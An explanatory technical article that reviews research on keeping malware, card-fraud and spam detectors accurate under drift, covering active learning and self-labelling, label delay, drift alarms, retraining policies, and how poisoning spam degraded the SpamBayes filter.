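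They also didn't compare the alarm with a fixed schedule that retrains equally often. An alarm that avoids 65% of retrainings retrains at about one batch in three, so the matching schedule would retrain at every third batch. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the result is due to the alarm's timing.

Such alarms also miss any change in P(y | X) that leaves P(X) unchanged, because they use only the features.

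### Choosing which apps to label

Retraining also needs labels, which take people a lot of time to produce. Haque, Kamol and colleagues cite estimates that an analyst can review about 80 apps a day, while more than 300,000 new malicious Android apps appear each month. In active learning, the detector selects which apps people label. The usual method, uncertainty sampling, selects the apps with the least certain classifications. The detector already classifies most of the others correctly, so labelling them would improve it little.

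*CITADEL* is also the name of a detector, and tests of its parts show how much the choice matters. Three versions ran on APIGraph. One never retrained, and the other two retrained monthly on 400 new labels:

| Labels added each month | Malware missed | Legitimate apps blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9.5% |
| 400 apps chosen at random | 25% | 1.2% |
| The 400 most uncertain apps | 11% | 0.4% |

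The two retrained versions had the same schedule and number of labels, but the one that selected its own training apps missed less than half as much malware as the other.

Chen and colleagues tried to improve on uncertainty sampling with contrastive learning, which trains a model to represent each app as a point, with similar apps close together and different apps far apart. An ordinary contrastive model treats two malware families as being as different from each other as they are from legitimate apps. When a new malware family called "admogo" appeared, such a model placed about half of the family's apps in or near the region of legitimate apps.

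Their version is hierarchical, meaning that it distinguishes degrees of similarity. For a chosen distance m, training pushes each pair of apps towards one of three arrangements:

- Two malicious apps from the same family should be as close together as possible.
- Two legitimate apps, or two malicious apps from different families, should be no more than m apart.
- A malicious app and a legitimate one should be at least 2m apart.

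All malware then forms one large cluster, with families as smaller clusters inside it. In one example, the model placed the "admogo" apps in the malware cluster although it had never trained on one.

Contrastive learning deals only with pairs, so the model also needs a way to measure uncertainty about a single app. Chen and colleagues invented a measure called pseudo loss. The detector predicts whether the app is malicious, pairs it with many labelled apps, and calculates how badly these pairs break the distance rules if the prediction is right. If it predicts that an app is malicious but the app's point lies among legitimate ones, many of the pairs are much closer than 2m. The pseudo loss is then high, and the app becomes a candidate for labelling.

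After initial training on apps from 2012, the detector goes through the same steps every month:

1. It classifies the month's new apps.
2. It selects the 200 with the highest pseudo loss.
3. Analysts label each one as malicious or legitimate and name the family of the malicious ones.
4. The detector continues training with the new labels included, and its next test is on the following month's apps.

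With 200 labels a month, the best earlier method missed 14% of malware and the new one missed 9%. The new method also blocked fewer legitimate apps, 0.48% instead of 0.86%, or about 4 instead of 8 in every 900. Both error rates fell, so the improvement can't have come from moving the threshold. The new method needed as little as an eighth of the labels to match the earlier methods' accuracy.

Part of the gain came from choosing better apps to label. Unlike the method it was compared with, the new method picked out apps from the family responsible for the most misses, so it recovered quickly when misses suddenly rose. Continuing to train the previous month's model also worked better than starting from scratch. Chen and colleagues suspected that this was because a few hundred new labels have little influence among a very large number of old ones.

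At an estimated 80 apps a day, one analyst can label 200 apps in two and a half days. However, APIGraph has only about 3,800 apps a month, so 200 labels covered about 5% of them. A security company that labelled 200 of 300,000 new malicious apps would cover less than 0.1%. If many new families appear in the same month, 200 labels might not include one app from each.

### What happened on the longer record

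Haque, Kamol and colleagues later ran Chen's method and several others on both APIGraph and LAMDA. They retrained monthly with up to 400 new labels. On LAMDA, they first trained on apps from 2013, and the test months ran from July 2014 to January 2025. The results are averages over all the test months.

| Method, with 400 labels a month | APIGraph: malware missed | APIGraph: legitimate apps blocked | LAMDA: malware missed | LAMDA: legitimate apps blocked |
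|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen's method | 10.2% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 89.8% |
| Linear classifier with uncertainty sampling | 12.5% | 0.8% | 3.5% | 92.0% |
| CITADEL | 9.5% | 0.3% | 24.0% | 2.3% |

Chen's method was almost as good as CITADEL on APIGraph, but on LAMDA it blocked nine out of ten legitimate apps, too many for practical use on a phone. Its F1 on LAMDA was 0.43, lower than the average of a little under 0.5 that a program blocking every app would have scored, going by the yearly counts.

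Monthly retraining replaced missed malware with false alarms. The same detector, trained once and never updated, missed 83.5% of the malware in LAMDA and blocked only 1.7% of legitimate apps. With monthly updates, it caught almost all the malware, but only because it blocked almost every app.

CITADEL trains on unlabelled apps as well as those that analysts have labelled. It makes two altered copies of each unlabelled app, one with about 1% of its features flipped and one with about 5%. If the detector is at least 95% confident in its prediction for the first copy, that prediction becomes a pseudo-label, and the detector is trained to predict the same label for the second. Suppose an app has one feature typical of known malware and one that was not in the training data. If the second copy loses the known feature, the detector has to rely on the new one, so it learns to associate that feature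 with malware. This method can train the detector on its own mistakes, as happened with an earlier detector called DroidEvolver. CITADEL also selects apps for analysts to label by combining three criteria: closeness to the decision boundary, distance from any labelled app, and low confidence.

It is not obvious why Chen's method failed. The contrastive part can't be the whole cause, because the plain linear classifier failed in the same way. Uncertainty sampling doesn't seem to be the cause either, since a version of CITADEL that chose apps only by their closeness to the decision boundary blocked just 2% of legitimate apps. One remaining difference is that CITADEL uses unlabelled apps. MORSE, an older method that also uses them, blocked 12% of legitimate apps.

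The set-up may also have contributed, since it is strange that a simple classifier with 400 fresh labels a month would block 92% of legitimate apps. The same researchers built LAMDA and designed CITADEL, the method that did best on it, so a replication by another group would be valuable. They did take some care to make the comparison fair, running Chen's method five times and keeping the apps used to tune it out of the retraining data.

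The averages suggest that the longer period of drift was not the main reason Chen's method failed on LAMDA, although Haque, Kamol and colleagues present it that way. The method blocked an average of 89.8% of legitimate apps over about 115 months. Even if it blocked every legitimate app in the months when it failed, it can have worked properly for only about twelve months in total. It must therefore have failed within roughly the first year of the test, not slowly broken down after seven good years, and a short part of LAMDA would have exposed the problem just as well.

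Besides length, LAMDA differs from APIGraph in its share of malicious apps, about 37% compared with 10%, and in the features it uses to describe apps. To vary the features, Haque, Kamol and colleagues built a dataset of apps from the same years as LAMDA, using MaMaDroid's features and, for the most part, 10% malware. Chen's method failed on this dataset too, but in the opposite way, missing 57% of malware while blocking 6% of legitimate apps. CITADEL missed 53% and blocked 5%.

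A good result on one seven-year record was therefore weak evidence of how an update strategy would do elsewhere. Chen and colleagues' method had also beaten the earlier ones on a second collection, of apps from 2019 to 2021, but that collection covered only three years and also had about 10% malware. A company choosing a strategy would learn more from several collections with different features and proportions of malware than from extra years of the same one. Length still matters, because a short record may contain at most one abrupt change, and a strategy can handle one well by luck.

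### How much of the drift comes from attackers reacting

In the LAMDA paper, Haque, Hossain and colleagues list three causes of drift: changes in how developers build apps, updates to Android, and malware authors adapting to avoid detection. They call the last the most significant. Some malware authors clearly try to evade detection. The Android trojan SoumniBot, for instance, scrambles its manifest, the file that declares an app's permissions and components, so that analysis tools have trouble reading it. But the decay Haque and colleagues measured combines all three causes, so we can't tell from it how large each one is.

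These studies only measure how detectors go out of date when nobody is trying to evade them in particular. Researchers trained the detectors on archived apps years after the malware came out, so malware authors can't have been reacting to them. They may instead have been reacting to the antivirus programs and app-store checks of the time. Evading those may also have fooled the research detectors, since different detectors often rely on similar features.

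A change in malware doesn't reveal its author's motive. Berruz Chungata and colleagues note that attackers modify malware both to evade detection and to add or change functions. The *CITADEL* paper gives the example of malware that switches from sending stolen data by text message to sending it by encrypted web traffic. The author may have wanted to hide the theft or may just have found the internet a better way to send data, and the app's features change the same way in both cases.

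As LightGBM aged on LAMDA, its miss rate rose from 2% to 64%, but it blocked fewer legitimate apps. If changes in legitimate apps had caused most of the decay, it should have blocked more of them, so the decay came mostly from malware that no longer looked like the old malware. This fits deliberate evasion, but it also fits new families written for new purposes. A detector may miss malware simply because it resembles nothing in the training data, as the ordinary contrastive model did with "admogo".

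The labels make evasion even harder to measure, because malware from the attackers who adapted most successfully is the most likely to be left out or mislabeled. Both *TESSERACT* and *LAMDA* take their labels from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. They count an app as malware if at least four programs flag it and as legitimate if none does, and leave out the rest. Malware flagged by only one to three programs is therefore missing from the data. Malware that no program flags is labeled legitimate, so a detector that caught it would be marked as having made a false positive.

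Measuring the attackers' share would require a record of which defences were in use and when they changed. Guerra and colleagues had something close to this for spam, because they could compare the release dates of filter rules with the decline of the tricks those rules detected. An archive of apps with dates and antivirus verdicts has no such record. A company could get better evidence by giving an updated detector to some randomly chosen users and checking whether malware authors changed their apps sooner where it was in use. This would be hard, because the same malware usually reaches users with and without the update.

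The archives also can't show how well a retraining strategy would work against attackers who study it, because the apps in APIGraph and LAMDA stay the same whatever the detector does. A real malware author could test new versions against each update, as Lowd and Meek's spammer did with his test accounts, and release only the ones that got through. Chen's method missed 9% of malware, and it would probably miss more if attackers could probe the detector.

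## What happens when the correct answer arrives late or only for some cases?

The experiments that compared retraining schedules for malware detectors assumed that correct labels were available immediately, but payment companies have to wait for theirs. A company must approve or refuse a card payment on the spot and may not find out whether the decision was right for 30 to 180 days, according to Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*. For consumer loans, which lenders score with similar models, the wait is 12 to 36 months.

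This wait is called label delay. Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams*, define it for an item x with label y as

V(x, y) = T(y) − T(x)

where T is the time at which each becomes available. If the label never arrives, V is infinite. Payment fraud has both problems, since some labels are late and others never come. Gomes and colleagues noted that most research on partly labelled streams had assumed that whatever labels exist arrive at once, so this combination was still largely unexplored.

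### Two sources of labels

A fraud detector scores every payment, and investigators provide the fast labels by asking the cardholders behind the riskiest ones whether they made the purchase. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) describes data from the payment processor Worldline, whose customers made about 200,000 payments a day. About 0.2% of these, or roughly 400 a day, were fraudulent, and investigators could check only 100 cards a day.

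The slow labels come from chargebacks, which happen when a cardholder disputes a payment he didn't make. Chargebacks also reveal frauds that nobody flagged. Once the usual time for disputes has passed, the company can treat the remaining payments as genuine, which gives it a label for nearly every payment it approved. A few of these labels are wrong, because some people never notice a small fraudulent charge.

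Neither source covers payments that the detector blocks automatically. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the travel site Booking.com, points out that a blocked payment can't lead to a chargeback, so the company doesn't find out whether it stopped a thief or turned away a customer. One remedy the paper mentions is a control group. If the company lets through a small random share of the payments it would have blocked, it loses money on the frauds among them but learns how often its blocks are mistaken.

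### A classifier for each kind of label

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, proposed training two classifiers. The feedback classifier, F, learns from investigators' verdicts on recent alerts. The delayed classifier, D, learns from payments old enough for their labels to have settled. The detector then takes a weighted average of the two scores:

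P(fraud | x) = w × P_D(fraud | x) + (1 − w) × P_F(fraud | x)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. Suppose w is 0.5 and investigators have just confirmed several frauds of a new kind. For another payment like them, F might give a probability of 0.9 and D only 0.1, because D has no examples of the tactic yet. The combined score is 0.5, which may be enough to put the payment among the day's alerts when very few payments in the stream are fraudulent.

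In tests on real transactions, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues got more precise alerts by training separate classifiers on the verdicts and the settled labels and combining their scores than by training one classifier on all the labels. Precision matters because every false alarm takes an investigator's time. At Worldline's volumes, each day adds about 200,000 settled labels and only about 100 verdicts, so in a pooled training set the most recent information would make up roughly one label in 2,000. They developed the method further in *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017), with experiments on more than 75 million transactions from three years.

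The feedback classifier would do poorly alone because nearly all its training examples looked suspicious to begin with, so they include almost no ordinary shopping. In Carcillo and colleagues' data, 0.13% of all cards were fraudulent, compared with 23% of cards with a risk score above 0.95 and 62% of those with a score above 0.99.

### A tactic that ends before its labels arrive

Suppose fraudsters use a new tactic to make 50 fraudulent payments a day from day 0 until day 20. Each chargeback arrives 45 days after its payment.

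| Day | What the delayed classifier can learn from | What the feedback classifier can learn from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about the tactic | The first verdicts, if the old detector flags any of the payments |
| 20, when the tactic ends | Still nothing | Up to 20 days of verdicts, or none |
| 45 | The first chargebacks, 25 days after the tactic ended | No new cases |
| 65 | All the chargebacks | No new cases |

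Retraining the delayed classifier more often would make no difference. Until day 45 it could retrain every hour and still have no labelled example of the tactic. If fraudsters use a tactic at a steady rate for L days and chargebacks take D days, then chargebacks from it can help to stop at most this share of its payments:

(L − D) / L

If a tactic lasts no longer than the delay, the share is zero. With a delay of 45 days, the share is a quarter for a tactic that lasts 60 days and half for one that lasts 90.

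The feedback classifier can react to a new tactic within a day, but only if the old detector ranks some of the fraudulent payments high enough for investigators to check them. If two of the first day's 50 payments are among the 100 riskiest, investigators confirm them as fraud, the classifier gives similar payments higher scores, and investigators find more the next day. If none ranks that high, the classifier may learn nothing about the tactic in all 20 days. This is a realistic outcome because fraudsters try to imitate the cardholder's normal behaviour. Investigators' feedback is therefore more useful against variations on known tactics than against really new ones.

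### Checking payments the detector did not flag

Investigators' verdicts are a biased sample because the detector picks which payments they check. A company could correct this by having investigators spend part of their time on exploratory labelling, which means checking some payments that the detector did not rank as the riskiest. Tax and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between exploiting what the model has already learned and exploring what it hasn't. Each exploratory check replaces one that would probably have found more fraud.

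Carcillo and colleagues measured the trade-off on 12 million Worldline transactions from 60 days. Their baseline method checked the 100 payments with the highest risk scores each day. The exploratory versions checked the top 95 and chose the other five differently:

- Random exploration picked any five payments.
- Uncertainty sampling picked payments with scores near 0.5.
- A third version used a statistical method that ignores labels.

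None of these did better than the baseline. Random exploration was significantly worse, as was the third version.

One reason is that five random checks a day make only 300 in 60 days, which should turn up less than one fraud if 0.2% of payments are fraudulent. In the example above, a new tactic accounts for 50 of 200,000 daily payments, so five random checks a day would have about a 2.5% chance of finding even one case before the tactic ended.

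Adding random payments to the training data without checking them did help. Each day, Carcillo and colleagues took 1,000 random payments, assumed that all were genuine, and trained on them together with the 100 verdicts. This raised the precision of the top 100 alerts by 5.84%. The assumption is a crude form of pseudo-labelling, but it is nearly always right, because 1,000 random payments contain only about two frauds. When the team also made exploratory checks of uncertain payments, the gain was slightly smaller, at 5.15%.

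The extra payments helped by giving the classifier examples of ordinary shopping. Duplicating genuine payments that investigators had already verified worked less well, and so did generating artificial ones. Carcillo and colleagues also tried discarding some or all of the investigators' false alarms to make the training data less biased. This made the results worse, probably because false alarms are the genuine payments that are hardest for the detector to tell from fraud. Precision was highest with about 4,000 assumed-genuine payments a day and fell when they added many more.

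The gain from the assumed-genuine payments was 3.21% when the two-classifier method scored whole cards instead of single payments. Exploratory checks again brought no improvement.

The method can mislabel frauds when their tactic is new. Over the tactic's 20 days in the example, a random sample of 1,000 payments a day would include about five of its 1,000 frauds, and the classifier would train on them as genuine. If the old detector had flagged none of the other frauds, the classifier would have only these mislabeled examples of the tactic until the chargebacks arrived.

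Sixty days is also a short time to judge exploration. It uses the same number of checks every day but helps only when fraud appears somewhere that the detector rates as safe, and there may have been few such cases. Research that Carcillo and colleagues cite found random checks better at detecting changes far from the decision boundary, and uncertainty sampling better at following changes close to it. Their own result is good evidence that five checks a day are too few to be worth making. It is weaker evidence about a company that can make hundreds, or about letting through a control group of payments that would otherwise be blocked.

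### When old tactics return

Fraudsters, like spammers and malware authors, sometimes retry old tactics. This makes late labels more valuable than they seem in the example, where the chargebacks came too late to stop any payments.

Suppose the same tactic returns on day 200. If the delayed classifier still trains on the chargebacks from the first attack, it can recognise the tactic that day. But many systems train only on recent data, so that outdated patterns don't mislead them. With a 90-day window and a 45-day label delay, the classifier on day 200 trains on payments made between day 65 and day 155. The first attack ended on day 20, so its chargebacks are no longer in the training data, and new ones don't arrive until day 245.

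A company can avoid this by keeping all its old frauds and discarding only old genuine payments. Storage is not a problem, because about 400 frauds a day adds up to 146,000 a year, fewer than the number of payments Worldline's customers made in one day.

If a company mixes old frauds with only recent genuine payments, the classifier may learn to tell old payments from new ones, the problem that Pendlebury and colleagues found with malware. Old frauds can also cause false positives, because something that once pointed to fraud, such as buying from a foreign website late at night, may since have become normal. It is therefore safer to keep some genuine payments from each period and to test on recent payments whether the old frauds still help.

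### Training on the next tactic in advance

Label delay would matter less if a company could prepare for a tactic before anyone used it. Zeager and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, tried this by treating card fraud as a repeated game. In each round, they worked out which strategy would get the most fraudulent payments past a logistic regression detector, assumed the fraudster would use it next, and retrained the detector to catch it. They needed no chargebacks from the new tactic because they knew which payments they had altered to imitate it.

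The researchers played the game with real transaction data and measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector scores a random fraudulent payment higher than a random genuine one. Over several rounds, the retrained detector's AUC rose relative to that of an unchanged detector.

The researchers modeled the fraudster themselves, much as Dalvi and colleagues modeled the spammer, so the result depends on whether real fraudsters choose the strategies the model predicts. Because the comparison was with an unchanging detector, it doesn't show whether anticipating the fraudster works better than ordinary retraining. Still, anticipation is one of the few ways to react before the labels arrive.

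### Detecting drift without labels

A company can also check the payments themselves for signs of drift as soon as they arrive, using tests like the drift alarms for malware detectors.

Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, designed such a test at American Express for very large volumes of data. It takes three sets of items: the detector's training data, a reference set from the same distribution, and the new data. The test proceeds as follows:

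1. It divides each set into the same number of small batches.
2. It measures the distance between each training batch and a reference batch, and between the same training batch and a batch of new data.
3. If the second distance differs from the first by more than chance would explain, averaged over all the batches, it reports drift.

Working in batches makes the test much faster than comparing the full sets many times over. Tan and colleagues tried several measures of distance on simulated data with 100 features. With no drift, the two in this table gave false alarms 3% and 6% of the time. Their sensitivity depended on the kind of drift:

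| Simulated change | Missed with maximum mean discrepancy | Missed with KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Average of every feature rises by 0.04 standard deviations | 1% | 91% |
| Correlation between features rises from 0 to 0.05 | 63% | 5% |

A company that doesn't know what kind of drift to expect can't tell which test to use, so Tan and colleagues trained a small neural network to combine several, using 170 earlier cases in which the correct answer was known. The network was right in 71.4% of new cases, compared with 57.5% for the best single test. But the new cases contained the same kinds of drift as the earlier ones, and all the data was artificial, without the irregularities of real payments.

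A fraud tactic would usually be much harder to detect than these simulated changes because it affects so few payments. If the 50 frauds in the example differ from ordinary payments by two standard deviations on some feature, they move the average of the day's 200,000 payments by 0.0005 standard deviations, while chance alone moves it by about 0.002. Monitoring a single shop or type of purchase would make the frauds stand out more, but a test on the whole stream will mostly detect changes in how customers shop.

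Like the malware alarms, these tests miss any change in P(y | X) that leaves P(X) the same. Solozobov demonstrated this with 1.37 million loans made over 11 years. He monitored the detector's scores, its confidence and the features of the loans, then altered the data in several ways. The monitors reacted strongly when he changed the features, but every reading stayed exactly the same when he changed only which loans had gone bad. This was inevitable because none of the monitors used the labels, but it shows how a fraud detector can get worse while all its monitors look normal. Solozobov reports the same limit on a public set of card-fraud data.

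Monitors can also react to harmless changes. In Solozobov's test, ordinary drift over the years pushed his combined warning score to its maximum, so the score could no longer distinguish that drift from the damage he had added. He also cites a study of supply-chain models in which every drift test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice. An alarm without labels is therefore a good reason to have investigators check more payments of the kind that changed, but a poor reason to retrain, because the company may not yet have labels showing whether the new payments are fraudulent.

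### Whether to retrain, alert people or roll back

Tran (2022) argues in a master's thesis, *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues*, that a company should update a fraud model only when this improves the system, instead of every night as many do. But until the labels arrive, it is hard to tell whether an update is an improvement.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tests a cautious policy for late or missing labels. The policy retrains the model only if a drift alarm has gone off, at least 70% of the items in the training window have labels, and accuracy has clearly fallen. If there are signs of drift but the other conditions aren't met, it alerts people and keeps the old model. A retrained model handles 20% of the traffic at first and then all of it. If it does worse than the old model, the policy rolls back to the old one.

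They compared this policy with six others on 13 data streams, eight of them real and five with artificial drift or corrupted data. For each policy they calculated

net utility = correct predictions − cost of retraining − cost of alerts − cost of rollbacks

and measured the costs in wrong predictions. When one retraining cost as much as one wrong prediction, the cautious policy didn't come first on any stream. The best results came from retraining at fixed intervals or after every drift alarm. On one stream of insect-sensor readings, where old patterns kept returning, retraining at fixed intervals scored about 245,500, the cautious policy 200,900 and no retraining 78,500.

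On four streams, the cautious policy beat fixed intervals, drift alarms and no retraining, but only when one retraining was counted as equivalent to at least 41 to 237 wrong predictions, depending on the stream. Above roughly 1,000 to 2,000, it was better never to retrain. The policy did avoid unnecessary retraining. On one stream it retrained twice before the artificial drift began, while the policy that followed every alarm retrained 17 times.

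Testing new models before full use lowered the alarm-based policy's net utility on 11 of the 13 streams, because the test rejected many models that would have been improvements. Even on a stream with subtly corrupted data, where rollback should have been most useful, the policy with testing rolled back models and still finished about 25,800 points behind plain alarm-based retraining.

None of the streams contained payments, and the scoring treated all errors as equally harmful. A payment company would therefore have to repeat the comparison with realistic costs for missed frauds and blocked customers. Low computing costs would then favour frequent retraining only if each update had enough new labels to learn from.

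Label delay also slows the trial of a new model. Under the cautious policy, the company waits for labels three times, first to retrain the model, then to assess it on 20% of traffic, and then to assess it on all traffic. If it relied on chargebacks that take 45 days, the waiting alone would take 135 days. Investigators could shorten this by checking each model's alerts and comparing how many were really fraud. This would take days instead of months, but it would not count fraud that both models missed.

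## When does retraining make a detector worse?

An update can leave a detector worse than the version it replaces, even if the labels arrive on time. An attacker may have planted some of the new training data, the detector may have learned from its own wrong answers as if they were correct, or its developers may have trained it against attacks that no working malware could carry out.

### Poisoned training mail

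A mail filter that retrains on incoming messages learns partly from text that spammers wrote. This lets it recognize new tricks, but it also lets spammers influence what it learns. Security researchers call this poisoning, and a filter that never retrained would be immune to it.

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested poisoning on SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They imagined an organisation that regularly retrains one filter on all its users' mail. The attacker can write anything in the body of a message, but he can't choose its headers or label. Every attack message enters the training data correctly labelled as spam.

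After training on attack messages that contain tens of thousands of ordinary words, the filter treats those words as signs of spam and begins to misclassify legitimate mail. The spammer benefits when people lose so many real messages that they switch the filter off or look through their spam folders. Spam padded with common words had already made some retrained filters block more good mail, but those spammers were only trying to get past the filter.

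A few attack messages are enough because most words are rare. In simplified form, SpamBayes scores a word as

word score = s / (s + h)

where s is the share of spam containing the word and h is the share of legitimate mail containing it. Suppose the training data holds 5,000 spams and 5,000 legitimate messages, and "quarterly" appears in 5 of the spams and 50 of the legitimate messages. Its score is 0.09, so it counts as a sign of good mail. If the attacker adds 101 spams that contain it, the score rises to 0.68. A word that was already in most messages would barely change, but the words that identify a message as legitimate are often much rarer.

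The most damaging realistic attack used 90,000 words common in online discussions. When attack messages made up 1% of 10,000 training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. An English dictionary of 98,568 words did less damage because it lacked slang and common misspellings.

The 1% figure understates how conspicuous the attack was. When attack messages made up 2% of the training mail, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the other messages combined. A limit on message length would have stopped this version of the attack, but an attacker could send shorter messages with better-chosen words.

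A more targeted version of the attack blocks particular messages. A contractor could try to keep a customer from seeing competing bids by sending spam that mentions the competitors, their products and their staff. Nelson and colleagues picked 20 legitimate messages as targets and sent 300 attack messages for each. When the attacker guessed 30% of a target's words, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. This attack is harder to notice because other mail arrives much as before.

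They tested two defences. Before the filter learns from a new message, the first defence trains small filters on 20 messages, with and without the new one, and compares their results on 50 others. If the new message causes too many extra mistakes, the defence leaves it out of the training data. This caught every dictionary attack message and rejected none of 120 ordinary spams. Each attack message reduced the filter's correct verdicts on legitimate mail by an average of at least 6.8, compared with at most 4.4 for ordinary spam.

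This defence requires extra training runs for every message, which would be a heavy load for a large provider. It also needs a set of older messages that the attacker hasn't poisoned. It failed completely against the targeted attack, because that attack is aimed at a message that hasn't arrived yet, so checking against older messages may reveal no damage.

The second defence retrains the filter on half the mail and uses the other half to set new thresholds. Poisoning raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so a higher threshold might still separate them. With the new thresholds, no legitimate mail was classified as spam. But even with 1% attack mail, almost all the spam landed in SpamBayes's "unsure" category, and people would have had to sort it themselves.

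An attacker who also controlled the labels could mark his own spam as good mail, teaching the filter to let later copies through. Nelson and colleagues expected such attacks to be more powerful but didn't test them. Any provider that learns from its users' reports faces this risk, since a spammer can open accounts and send reports too. Hotmail collected labels from more than 100,000 volunteers a day in 2007, so a spammer would have needed roughly 1,000 of the volunteers' accounts to control 1% of the labels. Comparing each account's labels with those of other recipients of the same message would make this harder, though a spammer with enough accounts could have them all give the same label.

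### Detectors that label their own data

A detector can also poison itself, without an attacker's help, by training on its own pseudo-labels. If it labels a new kind of malware as a legitimate app and then trains on that label, it becomes more confident in the mistake.

Suppose a new malware family produces 100 similar apps a month, and the detector is retrained on its own predictions, called pseudo-labels. If it recognises 70 of the apps, most of their pseudo-labels are correct, and retraining will probably help it recognise more. If it recognises only 30, most are wrong, and retraining will probably make it miss more.

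*DroidEvolver* (2019) described an Android malware detector that updated itself without human labels after its initial training. The detector combined the outputs of five linear classifiers. When one classifier's output differed too much from the group's, the system retrained that classifier, treating the group's output as correct.

In *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*, Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021) removed sources of bias from the original DroidEvolver experiments and repeated the evaluation. The detector's performance fell rapidly as it trained on its own mistakes. They traced this to flaws in how it produced and used pseudo-labels, and built a more robust version called DroidEvolver++.

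One of the biases was an unrealistic proportion of malware in the test data. This proportion matters for a detector that labels its own training data, because a larger share of its malware labels is wrong when malware is rarer. For example, if a detector blocks 90% of malware and 5% of legitimate apps, and half of 1,000 apps are malicious, it labels 475 as malware, 25 of them wrongly. If only a tenth are malicious, it labels 135 as malware, and 45 of those, or a third, are harmless.

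DroidEvolver++ reduced the problem but did not solve it. In *MORPH*, Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues (2024) ran it on Android apps from 2019 to 2021, with and without its self-updates. Its F1 score was 2.65% lower with the updates.

A related approach apparently worked for spam on blogs. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) described a group of classifiers that could detect when its performance might be falling and then retrain itself. It retrained far less often than it would have on a fixed schedule, and it stayed accurate without new manual labels. But the group can correct one member's mistake only if the others don't share it. If a new trick fools all of them in the same way, they will agree on the wrong answer and the system won't detect the problem. Blog spammers may have used fewer tricks of that kind than malware authors.

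#### Small steps and reliable labels

Self-labelling works best when the data changes gradually. Alam and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of points that slowly rotate around each other. After three steps, a classifier trained at the start does no better than chance, so its labels would be useless for retraining. But after one step it still labels most points correctly. If it retrains on those labels, its boundary rotates with the data and it can label the next step correctly too.

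Malware doesn't always change gradually. If a new family looks nothing like the training data, the detector may label every member legitimate, and retraining it on its own labels won't help. Alam and colleagues concluded that people have to label some examples in such cases.

MORPH tries to improve the pseudo-labels by treating malware and legitimate apps differently. Malware authors often disguise their apps as legitimate ones, while other developers have no reason to make their apps look malicious, so a low-confidence "malware" label is more likely to be right than a low-confidence "legitimate" label. Each month, MORPH randomly selects apps it rates at least 60% likely to be malware, and adds an equal number of the apps it rates most likely to be legitimate. It mixes these half and half with the original, human-labelled training data.

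On the Android apps, MORPH's self-updates raised the average F1 of the underlying neural network by about 4%. Slight signs of self-poisoning appeared towards the end of the two-year test, so the method may only have delayed the problem. When analysts labelled 100 apps every other month and MORPH updated itself in between, the detector did about as well as it did with human labels every month. The human labels also limited the effect of MORPH's mistakes.

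Two of the same researchers developed the idea further. Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025), in *ADAPT*, set a separate confidence threshold for each class and adjusted it every month:

new threshold = λ × average confidence + (1 − λ) × base threshold

The average covers all the month's apps that the detector assigned to the class, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the threshold follows the average. With XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, the base threshold was 0.97 for legitimate apps and 0.70 for malware. If the detector becomes less confident about new malware, the threshold can fall so that those apps still enter the training data.

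ADAPT also trains on blends of two randomly chosen apps, with their labels blended in the same proportions. This makes the detector less overconfident, so a high score is a better sign that a pseudo-label is correct. Like MORPH, ADAPT keeps the original labelled data.

The table gives average F1 scores on five collections. The detectors in every column except DroidEvolver++ use XGBoost. The last column is for a detector retrained on correct labels but without ADAPT's other techniques.

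| Files tested | Never updated | DroidEvolver++ | ADAPT | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android apps, 2020–2021 | 0.449 | 0.347 | 0.571 | 0.683 |
| Android apps, 2013–2018 | 0.665 | 0.423 | 0.732 | 0.855 |
| Windows programs, 2020 | 0.992 | 0.908 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Windows programs, 2018 | 0.923 | 0.769 | 0.935 | 0.931 |
| PDF files, 2012 | 0.979 | 0.608 | 0.986 | 0.992 |

Pseudo-labels closed about half of the gap to correct labels on the newer Android apps and about a third on the older ones. The Windows and PDF files had little drift to correct, but DroidEvolver++ still did badly on them, blocking 25% of legitimate Windows programs from 2018. The comparison changes both the classifier and the way it updates, so DroidEvolver++'s weaker classifiers probably explain part of its low scores.

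Keeping the original labelled data also seems to help. DroidEvolver++ and another method, which both update without that data, had the two lowest scores on both the PDF files and the 2018 Windows programs. Two other self-training methods that kept the data scored at least 0.87 on both collections. These methods differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Keeping the data could plausibly help because correct old labels limit the effect of wrong new labels that the detector assigns itself.

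ADAPT's improvement was clearest on the newer Android apps, where XGBoost missed 57% of malware instead of 66% and also blocked fewer legitimate apps. On the older apps, it missed 22% of malware instead of 43% but blocked 2.3% of legitimate apps instead of 1.0%. Because its threshold for malware was low, ADAPT had labeled some harmless apps as malware and trained on them, and such errors became more common after about four years. Another self-training method, Insomnia, was fairly stable on the older apps for two years before its performance dropped sharply, so a two-year test would not have revealed the problem.

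A few human labels could help more than all these pseudo-labels. In a separate experiment on the newer Android apps, analysts labelled the 50 apps with the most uncertain classifications each month. XGBoost reached an F1 of 0.813 with those labels alone and 0.817 when ADAPT added pseudo-labels for other apps.

*LFreeDA* (2025), a method for Windows malware, avoids repeated self-training to try to keep errors from building up. It trains the model that produces the pseudo-labels on old labelled files and new unlabelled ones together, so that the model can use features common to both. DroidEvolver and ADAPT instead produce pseudo-labels with a model that hasn't yet learned from the new files.

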